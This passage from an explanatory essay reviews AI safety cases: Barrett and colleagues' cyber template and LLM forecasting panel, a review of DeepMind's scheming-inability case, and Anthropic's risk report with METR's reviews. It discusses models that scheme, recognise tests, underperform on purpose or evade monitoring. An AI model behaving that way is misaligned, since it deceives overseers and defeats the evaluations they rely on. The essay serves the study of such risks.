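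Smaller steps also make a mismatch easier to see. Another part of the argument infers that an AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of losses over seven days, because no past novel attack caused that much in the seven days after its detection. The historical figures omit losses before detection. Barrett and colleagues think it quite likely that some attacks would go undetected for more than a day, since attackers have sometimes exploited weaknesses unnoticed for long periods. They present the fragment as an illustration, not as a strong argument.

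Feakins and colleagues present their own GSN safety case. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it by addressing two hazards. These are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they cite evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers cite decisions made throughout a system's development to argue that it is safe, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence.

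This broader range of evidence could help when a model might recognize that it is being tested. For example, if the developers removed weapons-related documents from the training data, the record of that work doesn't depend on how the model behaved in an evaluation. The evidence is still indirect, because the model might work out the missing information or get it from a search engine.

Feakins and colleagues include assurance claim points (ACPs) in their diagrams but don't write out the confidence arguments in the accompanying text. One of their examples shows why these arguments are needed. They mention research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that the developer might accept what remains as residual risk. Before anyone can treat the test result as the remaining risk in use, a confidence argument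 has to address whether the models recognised the tests and whether the test situations resemble real ones.

### Estimates from a panel of language models

To assign a probability to a claim such as "the developer takes the model offline within one day", somebody has to predict what executives would do. Forecasters often use the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

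They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were known but came after the model's training data. They report that the panel was better *calibrated* than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it rated 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. They then used it to estimate how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to be justified.

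| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73 per cent |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71 per cent |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69 per cent |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68 per cent |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut the system down | 67 per cent |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66 per cent |
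| Developers have limited knowledge of enhancements to the model | 62 per cent |
| The model schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19 per cent |

If these figures were right, the chance that none of the eight doubts is justified would be at most 27 per cent, because the most likely one has a 73 per cent chance of being justified. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts, so the figures apply to an unfinished template.

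Ten runs of the panel gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. That makes the method reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues wanted, but all 50 copies of the model can make the same mistake. The method also gives more weight to copies that change their estimates least between rounds, whether those estimates are steady because they are right or because the copies ignore the rest of the panel.

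The trial on Metaculus is encouraging but doesn't establish much about defeaters. Calibration alone is a weak test. If 35 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered "35 per cent" to every question would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between the events. Metaculus questions are also eventually answered, but nobody can easily find out whether 68 per cent was a good estimate for "Combined scores miss real capabilities". And a panel made up entirely of language models is an odd choice for judging whether language models scheme, and it gave that doubt by far the lowest probability.

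### Why the numbers were hard to reach

Barrett and colleagues then calculated confidence in the seven-day claim, using illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for its three supporting claims. Multiplying these gave 0.43, and including doubts about the side claims reduced the result to 0.2. They also added up the doubts instead, to avoid assuming independence, but the total exceeded 1, so the lower bound on confidence was zero.

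Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment. Seven of its parts need a probability, so each would need about 99.3 per cent, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent for claims that depend on how people will behave and how attackers will use a new technology. The fragment is only a small piece of the argument, and with 50 such parts, each would need about 99.9 per cent.

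After the misconfigured evaluations of 2026, an author should give reasons even for claims that seem to deserve complete confidence. One claim in the template is that the system scored no higher than a given baseline during evaluation. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such a claim can have a probability of 1 because it follows from the evidence, but it follows only if the recorded score is accurate.

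Assurance 2.0 also requires the author to assess the risk from each residual doubt by estimating how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it could do. This is difficult for novel attacks because nobody knows what they would look like, which is why the template relies on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on predicting the attack.

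They mention two ways to make the target easier to reach. The author of a safety case could find several different arguments for the same claim, so that one can make up for weakness in another. Or the author could put the uncertainty into the claim itself, for instance by arguing that the probability of losses above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. That would give decision-makers more useful information than a claim of "no risk", although the percentage would still need evidence.

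### DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind cited evaluations on substitute tasks as evidence that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

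In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards showing that it was.

They judged the evidence by asking whether the results were more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. The answer depended on how much was claimed.

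| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broader claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | It lacks such stealth in deployment | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably show the behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate | They lack basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak |

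The drop from moderate to weak reflects doubt about the appropriateness of the evidence, since it would remain even if every reported score were correct. The safety case needs the broader claims. The reviewers also found no proof that the model had not underperformed on purpose, and no clear statement of whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it.

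The team considered reporting numerical measures of support but decided against it because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the evaluations overlapped. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the outputs valuable.

The reviewers challenge the idea that severe harm requires stealth by citing two accidents, one of which is a weaker counterexample than they suggest. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own financial threshold at $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, but the CrowdStrike case meets it and is enough to make their point.

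The reviewers' findings on residual doubt concern the part of the argument that CC13 and CC23 cover in the 2011 pattern. DeepMind listed defeaters of its own, called them important and stated that the safety case should nevertheless hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found neither an estimate of those risks nor a reason for accepting them. Listing doubts without answering them supports the claim that the author has identified the deficits, but leaves the next claim unsupported.

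The safety case also included no assessment of how confident DeepMind was in the top claim or how confident it needed to be. The reviewers did not attempt one, because the argument still had open defeaters. They recommend that developers at least state which parts of a case they consider weakest. This would take little effort and help reviewers decide where to start.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. DeepMind expected it to apply to immediate successors of the model within four months. But the safety case relies on the model lacking abilities such as situational awareness and the planning skills behind stealth, and the developer is working to improve some of these because they also make a model more useful. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

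The reviewers held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether it had supported a decision to deploy the model or was exploratory research. DeepMind can fairly object that the paper may never have been meant to meet that standard. The reviewers praised the paper's clear structure and its openness about its own defeaters. Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review, and DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review does not report a response to the criticisms.

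### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in a similar way to a safety case, though it is not formally one. Its section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, contains eight claims. One is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post.

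Among the limitations Anthropic lists are that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and that their covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. An author should consider these doubts together, because if a model recognises tests, both its scores on tests of ability and its apparently good behaviour may be misleading. Two claims that seem to support each other could then fail for the same reason.

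METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

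A reader can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. In terms of the 2011 pattern, the conclusion had low sensitivity to doubts about alignment, because the model's limited ability to act covertly supported it separately. If a later model could act covertly, the same weak evidence about alignment would have to support far more of the argument.

METR's review is also limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its claims, but they had little opportunity to check that evidence independently. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which made METR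 think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every statement in that version was true.

Inability evidence appears to be running out for some risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blog post on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models now score close to the maximum. Once a model passes a test, the result can't support the claim that the model lacks the ability. The developer then needs a harder test that the model still fails, or an argument that the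 model is safe despite having the ability.
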